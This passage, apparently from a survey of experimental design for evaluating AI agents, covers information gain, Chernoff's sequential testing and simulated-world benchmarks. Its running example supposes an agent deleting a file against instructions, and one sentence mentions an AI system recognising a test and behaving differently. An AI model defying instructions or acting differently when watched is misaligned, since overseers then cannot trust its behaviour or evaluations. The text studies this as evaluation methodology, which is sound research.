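Box and Hill (1967) treated the identity of the true model as the unknown and looked for the experiment that would most reduce its entropy. That is the expected information gain of the previous section, applied to models. They couldn't compute it easily, so they maximised an upper bound. If model i has probability πᵢ and predicts a measurement with mean fᵢ and variance sᵢ² (noise plus uncertainty about the model's parameters), the bound in natural units is

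D = ½ Σ πᵢπⱼ [ (sᵢ² − sⱼ²)² ÷ (sᵢ²sⱼ²) + (fᵢ − fⱼ)² (1/sᵢ² + 1/sⱼ²) ],

with the sum taken over all pairs of models. Unlike T-optimality, this doesn't require the designer to choose one model as the true one, and it gives less weight to differences between uncertain predictions.

The bound can rank experiments wrongly. Suppose there are four equally probable models and the noise variance is 1. In experiment A the models predict 0, 0, 30 and 30, and in experiment B they predict 0, 10, 20 and 30. A can only separate one pair from the other, which gives 1 bit of information, while B identifies the model almost for certain, which gives 2 bits. Yet D is 225 for A and 125 for B, because it keeps growing with the squared differences between predictions, even after larger differences stop adding information. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, review this complaint about lumping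 models together, but add that separating groups of models decisively can be more practical than separating many models partially. Benchmark builders have little reason to use the bound, since a modern computer can estimate the information gain itself by simulation.

### How many tests a conclusion needs

Most investigations are sequences in which each result affects what to do next. Herman Chernoff's 1959 rule for choosing the tests starts from the divergence defined above. If each test adds D bits of evidence on average, and the investigator will tolerate an error probability of ε, the log-odds have to reach about log₂(1/ε). So

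expected number of tests ≈ log₂(1/ε) ÷ D.

In the deleted-file example, the agent deletes again in the reworded rerun with probability 0.1 if it misread the instruction and 0.9 if it was defiant. The rerun's divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 9 = 2.54 bits. By the formula, reaching an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 4 reruns, and one in a million about 8. The exact averages are 5 and 8.75 because the evidence arrives in steps of 3.17 bits. Asking the agent has a divergence of only 0.053 bits if the agent misread the instruction, so reaching one in a thousand would take about 190 questions, even if the answers were independent.

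The divergence depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a search of the logs finds signs of defiance with probability 0.3 if the agent was defiant and 0.01 if it wasn't. The divergence is then 1.12 bits per search if the agent was defiant and 0.45 if it wasn't. Chernoff's rule is therefore to assume that the currently most probable hypothesis is true and choose the test with the largest divergence from it to its closest rival.

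When the leading hypothesis has more than one rival, the best plan may be to mix tests. If test A gives 2 bits of evidence per test against the first rival and none against the second, while test B gives none against the first and 1 bit against the second, neither test alone can exclude both rivals. Using A a third of the time and B two thirds gives an average of 2/3 of a bit per test against each. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes this rate as the value of a zero-sum game in which the investigator picks the mixture and an opponent picks the rival that is hardest to exclude.

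Chernoff proved that the rule is optimal in the limit where the burden of each test is very small compared with the harm of a wrong conclusion. Real investigations are often far from that limit. In *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff (1973) acknowledged that the rule relies on a guess based on a few observations as much as on one based on many, so it can waste early tests on a hypothesis that happens to be ahead. He cited simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot of two problems, finding the odd coin in a group and matching three populations to known averages. When they stopped testing at error rates of about 5%, Box and Hill's method did better than Chernoff's.

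Naghshvar and Javidi's remedy, in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2012), is to start with tests that separate every pair of hypotheses and switch to Chernoff's rule only when the probability of one hypothesis passes a threshold above 50%. Both methods require the investigator to know the probability of every outcome of every test under every hypothesis. *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) points out this assumption in Chernoff's original rule. An AI system with a budget of five tests and only rough estimates of these probabilities shouldn't lose marks for departing from a rule designed for long sequences of tests.

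### Tests that are useful only together

The simplest way to plan a sequence of tests is to pick the one with the highest expected information gain, look at the result and repeat. This can fail completely. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file exactly when two settings differ, and each setting is independently on or off with equal probability. Checking either setting alone leaves the probability that they differ at 50%, so it gives 0 bits of information, while checking both gives 1 bit. Someone who looks only one step ahead would rate both checks as worthless and might never start.

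Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, showed how many extra tests one-step planning can require. In their example, one test reveals a key that gives no information about the answer by itself. Other tests each reveal one binary digit of the answer, but scrambled by the key, so each is worthless until the key is known. The remaining tests check possible answers one at a time. With 512 possible answers, a planner who reads the key and the nine digits finishes in 10 tests. An investigator who maximises either one-step information gain or the one-step value of information sees value only in the one-at-a-time checks, and needs at least 256 tests on average.

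The best plan takes account of everything that could follow. If each test costs 1 and a wrong conclusion costs L, the lowest expected cost from any state of belief is

V = min { L × probability that the leading hypothesis is false, 1 + expected V after the best next test }.

A program can solve this equation in a small simulated world by working backwards from the states where it is best to stop. In larger problems, this soon becomes impossible because there are too many possible sequences.

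Looking one step ahead works well when a problem is adaptive submodular, meaning that the expected benefit of a test never increases as results come in. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, proved that if results also never reduce the value already obtained, the one-step method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best plan's value for a fixed number of tests. The xor case is not adaptive submodular, because learning A raises the value of checking B from 0 to 1 bit.

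Sometimes a different score restores the condition. Golovin, Krause and Ray list all pairs of detailed possibilities that imply different answers, and choose the test that should eliminate the most pairs, weighted by probability. In the xor case there are four combinations of settings and four such pairs. Checking A eliminates three of the pairs whatever the result, so the method makes progress even though the check gives no information about the answer. They stated that the method's expected cost is at most the best plan's times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. The current text of *Adaptive Submodularity*, whose theorem they relied on, gives a squared logarithm for this kind of guarantee, so the weaker bound is safer to quote.

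When tests depend on each other, a benchmark that uses information regret should compare the cost and result of the whole sequence with those of the best plan. If it scored each choice separately, it would give an AI system the worst possible mark for reading the key first, even though that is the right move.

### When every listed hypothesis is wrong

The methods above assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Hainy and colleagues state this assumption at the start of their derivation. In a real investigation it may well be false, as it was when the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context and nobody had considered that possibility.

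Suppose the evaluator considers only misreading, which would produce a 10% deletion rate after rewording, and defiance, which would produce a 90% rate. The real cause is something else, which produces a 40% rate. In 50 reruns the agent deletes the file 20 times. Each surviving file multiplies the odds on misreading by 9 and each deletion divides them by 9, so even starting odds become 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1 in favor of misreading. The information gain is almost the full 1 bit of initial uncertainty, but the conclusion is false. If misreading were the cause, 20 or more deletions would occur about once in 42 million such experiments.

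More data makes this worse, because the probabilities settle on whichever listed hypothesis diverges least from the truth, however poor it is. If the true rate is exactly 50%, neither hypothesis is closer, and the odds between them drift at random. After 50 reruns, a typical result is six more of one outcome than the other, which gives odds of about 500,000 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. A second evaluator who repeated the experiment could be equally certain of the other.

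Choosing tests by expected information gain does not protect against the possibility that every listed hypothesis is wrong, because the calculation uses only those hypotheses. It favors tests for which they predict different results, and these may not be the tests that would show all of them to be wrong.

One precaution is to include a vague extra hypothesis, "something else", under which every deletion rate is equally probable. If the evaluator starts by giving it 10% and splits the rest evenly among the other hypotheses, then after the same 20 deletions the odds are about 200,000 to 1 in favor of "something else" over a misreading. This works because the error shows up as an unexpected rate. It wouldn't reveal an unlisted cause that produced the rate expected from a misreading.

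Model checking tests whether each hypothesis fits the data, regardless of how well its rivals fit. Olofsson and colleagues contrast Box and Hill's method, which keeps the least inaccurate model, with Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti's chi-squared test, which can reject every model. In the example, the evaluator might reject the misreading hypothesis after 11 or more deletions in 50 reruns. This rule would wrongly reject the hypothesis in 0.9% of experiments if the true deletion rate were 10%, and correctly reject it in 99.8% if the rate were 40%.

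A test of fit can only detect errors that show up at the points measured. If the true function is x³ and the evaluator measures at −1, 0 and 1, a straight line passes any test of fit, because x³ equals x at those points. The evaluator needs some measurements elsewhere, even though this leaves fewer for the points that best separate the line from x².

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence, called severe testing, on this idea. In her view, data support a claim only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false. Checking a function only at −1, 0 and 1 is not a severe test of whether it is a straight line, because x³ would pass too. Likewise, 5 deletions in 50 reruns are good evidence that the rate is well below 40%, but poor evidence that the agent misread the original instruction, since a defiant agent that obeys insistent wording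 would produce the same number.

Many Bayesians object that severity depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, when only the likelihood of the actual result should count. Mayo replies that a procedure's capacity to detect errors is part of what makes its results evidence. The dispute matters less when planning an experiment, because there is no result yet and both sides must consider all the possible ones. Unlike information gain, severity requires the evaluator to look for ways the favoured claim could be false beyond those already listed. It doesn't specify how much of the budget to spend on this search, which can't cover errors nobody has imagined.

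### What a score against the best design can certify

Comparing an AI system's plan with an optimal design for the same hypotheses, available tests, likelihoods and budget shows how much of the achievable evidence the plan would obtain. A high score shows that the system chooses well within those limits, but not that it could have listed the hypotheses and tests or estimated the likelihoods itself. The score also doesn't cover investigations of another AI system that recognises the test and behaves differently because of it, since the likelihoods would then be wrong.

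A benchmark can partly measure whether a system notices that every listed hypothesis is wrong by leaving the true one off the list in some cases. In those cases, a good investigator should spend a little of the budget on checks and report that nothing on the list fits. The benchmark also needs cases in which a listed hypothesis is true, because otherwise a system that always reports a misfit would get full marks. It should report the rates of missed misfits and false alarms separately from the regret score, because averaging them together would let efficient choices hide confident mistakes.

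## Simulated worlds where the right answer is known

In this section, a simulator is a program that takes an experiment as input and returns a result, using rules that the AI system being tested can't see. Whoever writes the simulator knows the true hypothesis, the possible experiments and the probability of every outcome, which is enough to compare the system's experiments with the best ones. The tester can run the simulator on experiments the system didn't choose to estimate how much each would have revealed. They can also repeat the investigation with random experiments to find out how much the system's choices mattered.

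Suppose people catch a disease after either half a day or two days on average, and an investigator may examine one person once to find out which. If the infection rate is constant, the probability that the person has caught the disease by day t is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, examining the person after 2.4 hours gives 0.03 bits of expected information, because few people have caught the disease by then under either hypothesis. Waiting five days gives 0.04 bits, because almost everybody has caught it. Examining the person after one day gives 0.18 bits. Any proposed time can be scored this way, regardless of what the examination finds.

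### BoxingGym

Gandhi and colleagues built BoxingGym (2025) on this principle. Each of its ten environments is a probabilistic program based on a real scientific model. In one, the agent chooses when to count infections as a disease spreads. Others cover the growth of dugongs, predator and prey populations, hidden sources of a signal, and people's choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. The agent runs up to ten experiments, seeing each result before it chooses the next, and then predicts outcomes it hasn't observed.

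The regret calculation draws 100 random experiments, estimates the expected information gain of each, and compares the agent's choice with the best of them. This takes little compute, but it can miss rare good experiments. A hundred random draws have a 63% chance of including at least one experiment from the top 1%, but only a 10% chance of including one from the top 0.1%.

The gain also assumes that the investigator knows the form of the true model and is unsure only of its parameters. An agent that doesn't know the form may sensibly run an experiment to identify it, but the regret score can penalise that choice.

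BoxingGym also tests how well an agent can explain what it has learned. After ten experiments, the agent writes a short explanation for a novice, a copy of GPT-4o that has run no experiments and must make predictions from the explanation alone. Novices did worse than the agents that had experimented, and the explanations helped more with predicting animal growth than moral judgements. A novice's poor score could be due to the experiments, the analysis or the writing, and the test can't distinguish between them.

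The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the strongest of the six models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gandhi and colleagues ran every environment with and without background information, and after ten experiments the models often did better without it. Sometimes a model made a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades symmetrically around the origin, and kept it despite further results. In the rewards environment, more experiments led to worse predictions.

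GPT-4o had the lowest regret and predicted well in several environments. But Qwen-2.5-32B predicted well in some environments despite higher regret, so predictive accuracy can't substitute for a design score. With only five runs per model in each environment, small differences mean little. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) builds on these environments, though it scores forecasts.

### Laws that no textbook contains

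If a simulated world follows real physics, a model can recite the law instead of discovering it. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by altering known laws, for instance changing an exponent or replacing an addition with a multiplication. It has 108 altered laws from 12 areas of physics, each placed in three settings of increasing complexity, for a total of 324 tasks. GPT-5, the best of 11 models, found the right equation 76% of the time overall, but only 40% for the most heavily altered laws in the most complex settings. These scores cover only the final equation, so they don't separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at fitting formulas.

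*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses stranger, invented physics and makes it possible to study experimental design separately. Its 22 worlds include one with invisible particles, one where a force periodically reverses direction, and one where space pushes everything one way. In each round, the agent chooses the positions, velocities and measurement times of test particles and gets back noisy trajectories. After at most 16 rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The agent passes if the program's error is below 10% of the variation in the test trajectories and another model gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10 on a rubric written by people.

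Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models, passing half the worlds at least once in five attempts but only 26% on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 passed 36% in five attempts and 22% in one, and no open-weight model passed more than 9% in five. If Opus 4.7 had had a 26% chance on every attempt, it would have passed 78% of the worlds at least once in five attempts, but its failures were concentrated in the half that it never passed.

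Newer versions of both models exist, and a better procedure also improves performance. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 maintain several rival causal models and run the experiments on which their predictions differ most. GPT-5.5's pass rate over five attempts rose from 27% to 64%. The procedure also changed how it revised its hypotheses, so better experiments may account for only part of the gain.

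To separate design from inference, Wiemann and colleagues repeated the test with random starting positions for the particles. The agent still saw the results and proposed laws, so the difference in its score comes from its choice of experiments. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments than with random ones. Opus 4.7 kept improving with more rounds, while GPT-5.5's explanations and pass rate did not improve significantly after four.

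The open-weight models did about equally well either way. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that these models don't make meaningful use of their experiments. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that the experiments were bad, because a model that can't analyse trajectories will fail even with excellent data. A tester could check the quality of the experiments by giving each model's data to the same strong analyst or fixed statistical program and comparing how often it finds the law.

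Two runs of Opus 4.7 in the world with the reversing force, which differed only in the random seed, show what good design looks like. In one, the model noticed that velocities were oscillating, measured for much longer and found the law. In the other, it guessed early that the force was constant in time and fell off as 1/r (in inverse proportion to distance), then measured at shorter and shorter times. Over such short times, a force that reverses later looks the same as one that never does, so every new result agreed with the wrong law.

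Wiemann and colleagues' breakdown of failures only partly supports their claim that the failures come mainly from insufficient experimentation. They had Opus 4.7 read the transcripts of 50 runs that failed on prediction and assign each a main cause. It listed experiments that didn't distinguish between hypotheses as the main cause in 8 of its own 30 failures and 1 of GPT-5.5's 20. The most common cause, with 15 failures, was never considering the right kind of law.

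### When nobody supplies the hypotheses

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem directly. Its world begins with a tutorial in which every visible object works independently at its own rate. Later the whole system keeps stalling, which the tutorial's theory can't explain. This happens because several objects can share one hidden individual, which acts through only one of them at a time, and scheduled maintenance keeps merging these individuals until most objects are inactive. The agent has 200 budgeted actions to work this out, and must then predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

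The world has four versions, which differ in whether the agent gets a description of the general form of the hidden law and whether the evidence is scattered across instruments or partly collected into aligned records. Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played 12 instances of each version. Without the description, they rejected the tutorial's theory in 46% of episodes on average, but none proposed the hidden individuals. When the evidence was scattered, the description increased the interventions they requested from 5.0 to 14.8 per episode. But averaged over both kinds of evidence, it helped the models make only about one more of the world's 18 findings.

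No system got all three readings right within 200 actions, although a script can collect the necessary evidence and make the prediction in 39. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, running in their developers' own agent software, made about twice as many findings as the other models on the same instances. Fable 5.1 made one exact prediction when given 600 actions and both kinds of help.

The final prediction is a poor measure of design, however. When Li and colleagues gave a model the complete record from the scripted route, it still failed to predict the readings. The record of what each agent observed is a better measure of its experiments. Three changes to the tutorial's theory each required evidence from three parts of the world. The eleven models collected all the evidence for at least one change in only 11 of 512 episodes.

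*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also removed the question that models had to answer. The researchers put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, without telling them that 14 of the 15 rooms each had one altered physical law. GPT-6 Astra discovered the law in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other models never did. When the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. Part of the difficulty is therefore deciding what to investigate, which a test with a stated question can't measure.

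In one of its successes, Astra designed an experiment to decide between two hypotheses. A red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and a second collision restored them. The balls could be exchanging colours, or each could be flipping its own colour. Astra collided two red balls, which should both stay red if balls exchange colours and both turn blue if they flip. Both stayed red, as the exchange hypothesis predicts.

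*EurekaBench* is closer to real research, but it cannot be scored exactly. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists to build its 26 tasks from partly solved problems in six fields. The agents experiment in research simulators, such as models of fusion reactors or a worm's nervous system, and submit a mechanism. The mechanism's predictions are checked against test data, and two AI judges decide how many of 306 yes-or-no questions about scientific insight can be answered from it. The simulators' equations are known, but nobody has a complete explanation of the phenomena they produce.

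Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 47.4% on prediction, close to the 48.8% for the scientists' published mechanisms. On insight, Fable 5.1 scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Astra 29.4%, compared with 69.7% for the published mechanisms. The comparison favours the scientists, because they had no four-hour limit and the questions drew on their findings. Still, experts who read the logs found cases where an agent had a doubt but didn't run an available experiment to resolve it. In a fusion task, for example, Fable 5.1 suspected that a result might be a numerical artefact but never changed the setting that would have tested this.

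### What to tell the system

Someone building a simulator has to decide whether to name the variables. Names let a model use what it knows, as a scientist would, but may also let it recall the answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested for recall by asking 14 models to write published formulas from only a description of the variables. Every model could write the formula for 11 of the 118 problems, and none could for 46. For the experimental tasks, the researchers added new terms to the published formulas.

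Even then, a model can earn marks from memory. Their scale gives half marks for finding the published part of a formula, so a model that recited it every time would score 50% without learning anything from its experiments. The builder can detect this by also scoring the model without letting it run experiments. Another sign of recall is that the model submits the textbook law in a world where it is false.

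Anonymous variables prevent most recall, but they also remove knowledge that would be useful in real work. It makes sense to run both named and anonymous versions, as BoxingGym does, or to vary the level of background knowledge, as *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) does. If the score falls when the names are removed, the model was relying on knowledge or memory. Altering the law while keeping the names will show which.

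Choosing between a fixed menu of experiments and free design involves a similar trade-off. With a menu, the builder can compute exactly which experiment is best, but the model doesn't have to come up with it. A random choice from a menu of four is right a quarter of the time, and the options provide clues about what matters. A model that does well only with the menu can recognise good experiments but not invent them.

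If the model can propose anything in words, someone has to judge whether the proposal is feasible and what it would reveal. In DiscoverPhysics, the agent instead chooses numbers, such as positions and times, which gives it enormous freedom while ensuring that the simulator can run every choice. A builder could also estimate the information gain of each choice by adding a list of rival laws with prior probabilities.

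### Noise and prices

Without noise, a single measurement distinguishes two fully specified laws wherever their predictions differ, even slightly. Nearly every experiment is then a good one, so careful design gives little advantage. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran NewtonBench without noise, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a system would plan measurements in a noisy world. Zheng and colleagues found that even slight noise sharply reduced the share of correct equations.

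Too much noise makes every system fail, and how much harm a given nominal level does depends on the world. In DiscoverPhysics, explanations of a world with two particles got much worse once noise exceeded 20%, but Opus 4.7 still explained a world with 26 particles well at 50%. According to its log, it planned longer runs and repeated trials to average out the noise. The builder should try several levels and keep the ones where good experiments succeed much more often than random ones.

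Many benchmarks only count experiments, so a quick check counts as much as a long study. *MaD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a fixed budget, and more precise measurements use more of it. How much more they use determines whether choosing between precise and rough measurements takes any skill. Averaging four rough measurements halves the noise, so if a single measurement with half the noise uses four times as much of the budget, the two options are equally good. If it uses only twice as much, the agent should take the precise measurement.

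A budget that is too large hides wasteful experiments. When Yang and colleagues raised their limit from 100 turns to 500, GPT-6 Astra still used about 40 and made no more discoveries. A builder can check whether a budget is too large by giving random experiments the same budget. If they succeed nearly as often as the model's own experiments, the builder should reduce the budget until the random ones succeed much less often.

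### Reference policies and lucky answers

A reference policy is a way of choosing experiments that the tester compares with the model's. Random choice sets a floor, but a model can beat it and still be far from good. A scripted route, like the 39-action one in UltraDiscovery, proves that the task is possible, but its author knew the answer and could skip every dead end. A fairer ceiling is a program that starts with the same hypotheses as the model and chooses experiments by expected information gain, or by looking several steps ahead when tests are useful only together. Reporting the model's score relative to this ceiling and the random floor makes it comparable across worlds of different difficulty.

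Correct answers can also come from guesses, so Yang and colleagues required both a correct law and experiments that supported everything in the report. Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, but none of those reports passed the check on evidence, so its discovery rate was zero. GPT-6 Astra's experiments nearly always supported its reports, but only 19% of those reports gave the complete law. In the room with ordinary physics, 36% of reports across all the models claimed an altered law that didn't exist or gave an unsupported explanation.

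Accurate prediction doesn't rule out luck or error either. In one DiscoverPhysics world, gravity fades more slowly with distance than under an inverse-square law. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law, and its predictions still passed easily, with an average squared error of 0.0005, because the two laws were not distinguishable on the test trajectories. The mistake showed up only in the explanation score, which was 5 out of 10. Benchmark builders should choose test cases on which plausible but wrong laws fail, which is itself a problem of designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses.

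Building worlds in pairs is another safeguard. DiscoverPhysics has a world with a steady 1/r force as well as the one where a 1/r force periodically reverses. An agent that measures only at short times will report a steady force in both, so it would pass a benchmark that included only the steady world. If the agent must solve both worlds to get credit, it has to run the experiment that distinguishes them.

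## Finding the step at which an investigation fails

A wrong final answer doesn't show which step of the investigation failed. In the deleted-file case, the investigator might have left out the right hypothesis, chosen a weak test, rerun the task too few times or misread a decisive result.

Systems with very different weaknesses can get the same final score. A system that gets each of four independent steps right 80% of the time solves about 41% of its cases (0.8⁴). So does a system that always gets three of the steps right and the fourth 41% of the time. The second system has poor design skill if its weak step is choosing tests, but its design skill may be excellent if the weak step is reading results.

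To tell these systems apart, a tester needs a record of every test each system ran and a known truth to check the record against. It also helps to do one step for a system and measure how much its score improves.

### Buying evidence about direct causes

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used both methods on 6,727 investigations by 13 models. Each investigation concerns a simulated population with one outcome and several variables that might affect it. The variables have random names, so background knowledge doesn't help. The agent must identify the outcome's direct causes and estimate the size of each effect. It can buy observations, which show the variables as they naturally occur, or experiments, in which it sets chosen variables to chosen values in two random groups. The price depends on how many individuals the agent samples, and experiments cost more per individual.

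The main difficulty is telling direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose raising A by one unit raises B by 2, and raising B by one unit raises the outcome by 3. If the agent raises A by one unit and lets B vary, the outcome rises by 6, just as it would if A acted directly with an effect of 6. If the agent instead holds B at the same value in both groups, the outcome stops responding to A, so A can't be a direct cause. Without holding B fixed, the agent can't tell the two hypotheses apart, however many individuals the experiment includes.

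Liu and colleagues set the budgets by pricing a competent strategy for someone who doesn't know the answer. The strategy uses observations to screen the candidates, then runs a controlled experiment on each one that remains:

reference price = 10(p + 1)cₒ + min(2k, p) × (16σ² ÷ δ²) × cₑ.

Here p is the number of candidates, k is the number of direct causes, and cₒ and cₑ are the prices of observing one individual and experimenting on one. The noise is measured by σ², and δ is the smallest effect that can occur. The 2k allows for false leads from the screening. The term 16σ² ÷ δ² comes from the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. With ten candidates, two direct causes, prices of 0.1 and 1, and σ² ÷ δ² = 0.4, each controlled experiment needs 6.4 individuals and the reference price is 11 + 25.6 = 36.6. The median in the benchmark is 31.7.

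Agents normally get five times the reference price. With that budget, a scripted procedure that runs a controlled experiment on every candidate finds exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. With only the reference price, it succeeds in 79. Another script runs no experiments but buys observations and adjusts statistically for the other variables, and it succeeds in 296 of 300 trials at the reference price. The simulated worlds contain no hidden causes, so this adjustment works and experiments are optional.

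### Charging each error to a step

The task requires four abilities: designing an experiment that isolates one effect, covering every candidate, making each test large enough, and resolving conflicting evidence. For each candidate that an agent got wrong, Liu and colleagues examine the agent's experiments and attribute the error to the step at which it stopped. They count failures of the first three abilities as experimental design errors, which make up 94.4% of the attributed errors when effects are linear and 84.5% when they follow curves.

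The breakdown below covers 3,643 errors in the linear setting. The last column shows what happens if observations count as evidence too.

| What the agent did about the candidate | Experiments only | Experiments or observations |
|---|---|---|
| Never experimented on it | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Experimented without holding the others fixed | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Ran a controlled experiment that was too small | 11.2% | 11.2% |
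| Had enough evidence but answered wrongly | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Submitted with the matter otherwise unresolved | 3.6% | 3.6% |

In most "design" errors, the agent didn't test a candidate at all, rather than testing it with a badly constructed experiment. Because an agent can't misread a result it never obtained, the low rate of reading errors in the middle column doesn't show that agents read evidence well.

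For the last column, Liu and colleagues ran the statistical adjustment themselves on the observations each agent had collected, and treated the agent as having had enough evidence wherever this gave the right answer. The share of design errors fell from 94.0% to 31.3%. The starting figure is 94.0% rather than 94.4% because some investigations had no stored observations. In 80% of the linear investigations with stored observations, the agent already had enough data to identify the causes.

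The 31.3% is a lower bound because its calculation assumes that agents did an analysis they never did. An agent that buys useful data and never analyses it has failed at analysis, but if it had no plan for the data when it bought them, it has also failed at design. The evidence therefore supports a range from about a third to nearly all, with the headline figure at the top.

This result is also mostly about one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model that Anthropic has since superseded, made 2,876 of the attributed errors, and no other model made more than 134. The share of errors caused by experiments without controls also depended on the kind of world, from 44% where some variables acted through others to only 1% where none did.

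### Doing part of the work for the agent

Researchers can avoid having to classify errors by supplying the evidence themselves. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made results for 15 worlds. It found exactly the right causes in 14 worlds when the results came from controlled experiments, and in 9 when the experiments had left the other variables free. So it could usually interpret good evidence, but it often failed to notice or correct for poor controls.

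Fifteen worlds are too few to be sure of the difference. At best, the two versions gave different results in five worlds, and the version with controlled evidence did better in all five. If the type of evidence made no difference, all five would still favour the same version one time in 16. A related test gives stronger evidence that the model has a problem with designing experiments. When the researchers showed the same model the full causal structure of 15 worlds and asked it only to measure the effects, it didn't run a controlled experiment in any of them.

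With 125 times the budget, Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 17% to 78% because it tested more candidates, but its experiments didn't improve much. It ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of investigations at the largest budget, and in none at smaller ones. A set of four basic statistical tools did better at the smallest budget than the extra money did, by making use of cheap observations. This suggests that much of the problem was analysis. But in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), access to statistical tools often led models to abstain more instead of experimenting more usefully.

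Limiting how much the agent could buy in one purchase had a larger effect on its behaviour. It raised the success rate from 21% to 64%, and the share of investigations with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. Success peaked at a limit of 7 individuals, close to the 6.58 that the power formula required, so the limit in effect set the sample size for the agent.

Adding a five-step procedure to the prompt also worked. Three models that had run no controlled experiments then ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per investigation, and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of worlds. GPT-6 Astra, which runs controlled experiments unprompted, scored 100%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a prompt can produce the behaviour but not the capability. Yet two other models that experiment unprompted scored only 60% and 53%, below two of the prompted ones, so in the linear setting the contrast between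 prompted and unprompted models depends on GPT-6 Astra. The scores also appear to be fractions of 15 worlds, so each world would account for almost seven percentage points.

The nonlinear results support the conclusion better. Three weaker models with the procedure had typical errors of 0.16 to 0.37 in their estimated effect curves, while eight stronger models without it had errors of 0.05 to 0.12.

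The record of experiments also shows when a correct answer was lucky. Liu and colleagues ran six models on the same 15 worlds. The two weakest models gathered enough experimental evidence to settle only 2% and 5% of the candidates, but they still named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of worlds.

### Predicting what each hypothesis implies

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, located the failure at a different step. They gave seven older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, simulated organisms with 20 genes and one hidden fault. The models could raise, lower or block each gene and watch three traits, then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. In 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Opus 4.6 restored the traits every time but scored only 55% on naming the fault. Changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another,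 so a score based on the treatment alone would have hidden the mistake.

The researchers could simulate every experiment under every possible fault, so they knew which experiments discriminated between the true fault and an alternative. The models chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice. They ran at least one in 91% of sessions, but this takes no skill, since 18 random experiments would include one 98% of the time at a constant rate of 19.2%. In the sessions where they ran one, the models named the right fault only 30% of the time, so they mostly failed to use the evidence they had.

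To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues showed all seven models the same records of 43 investigations. When they also supplied two candidate faults and the result each predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it, but often couldn't work out what each hypothesis implied.

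This helps explain why the two studies disagree. An investigator needs to know how likely each result is under each hypothesis, both to choose a test and to interpret its result. A model that can't derive these likelihoods will seem bad at designing experiments if the tester examines the tests it chooses, and bad at reasoning if the tester examines its conclusions.

Newer models fail at other points. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on repairing simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, within 15 experiments. Each system has about 25 controls. Some act on the cause of the fault, while others relieve only the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The table gives the percentage of investigations that reached each milestone.

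| Milestone | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94 | 59 | 55 |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89 | 44 | 49 |
| Ran a working fix | 50 | 39 | 20 |
| Recommended a working fix | 50 | 39 | 20 |
| Also explained the cause | 41 | 17 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra usually found the right control but often missed the right dose or a second control needed for the fix. Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the right control by itself, or tested it in the wrong direction. Once a model had run a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time.

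Limited memory accounts for some of these failures. The agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, the share of systems it both repaired and explained rose from 41% to 56%. The milestones show how far an investigation got, but Chen and colleagues caution that attributing a failure to causal reasoning, statistics or search would take further controlled experiments.

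### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

In real research, nobody can compute what every experiment would have shown, so a tester has to rely more on transcripts. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions. They found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, the figure Bisht and colleagues cited, and revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

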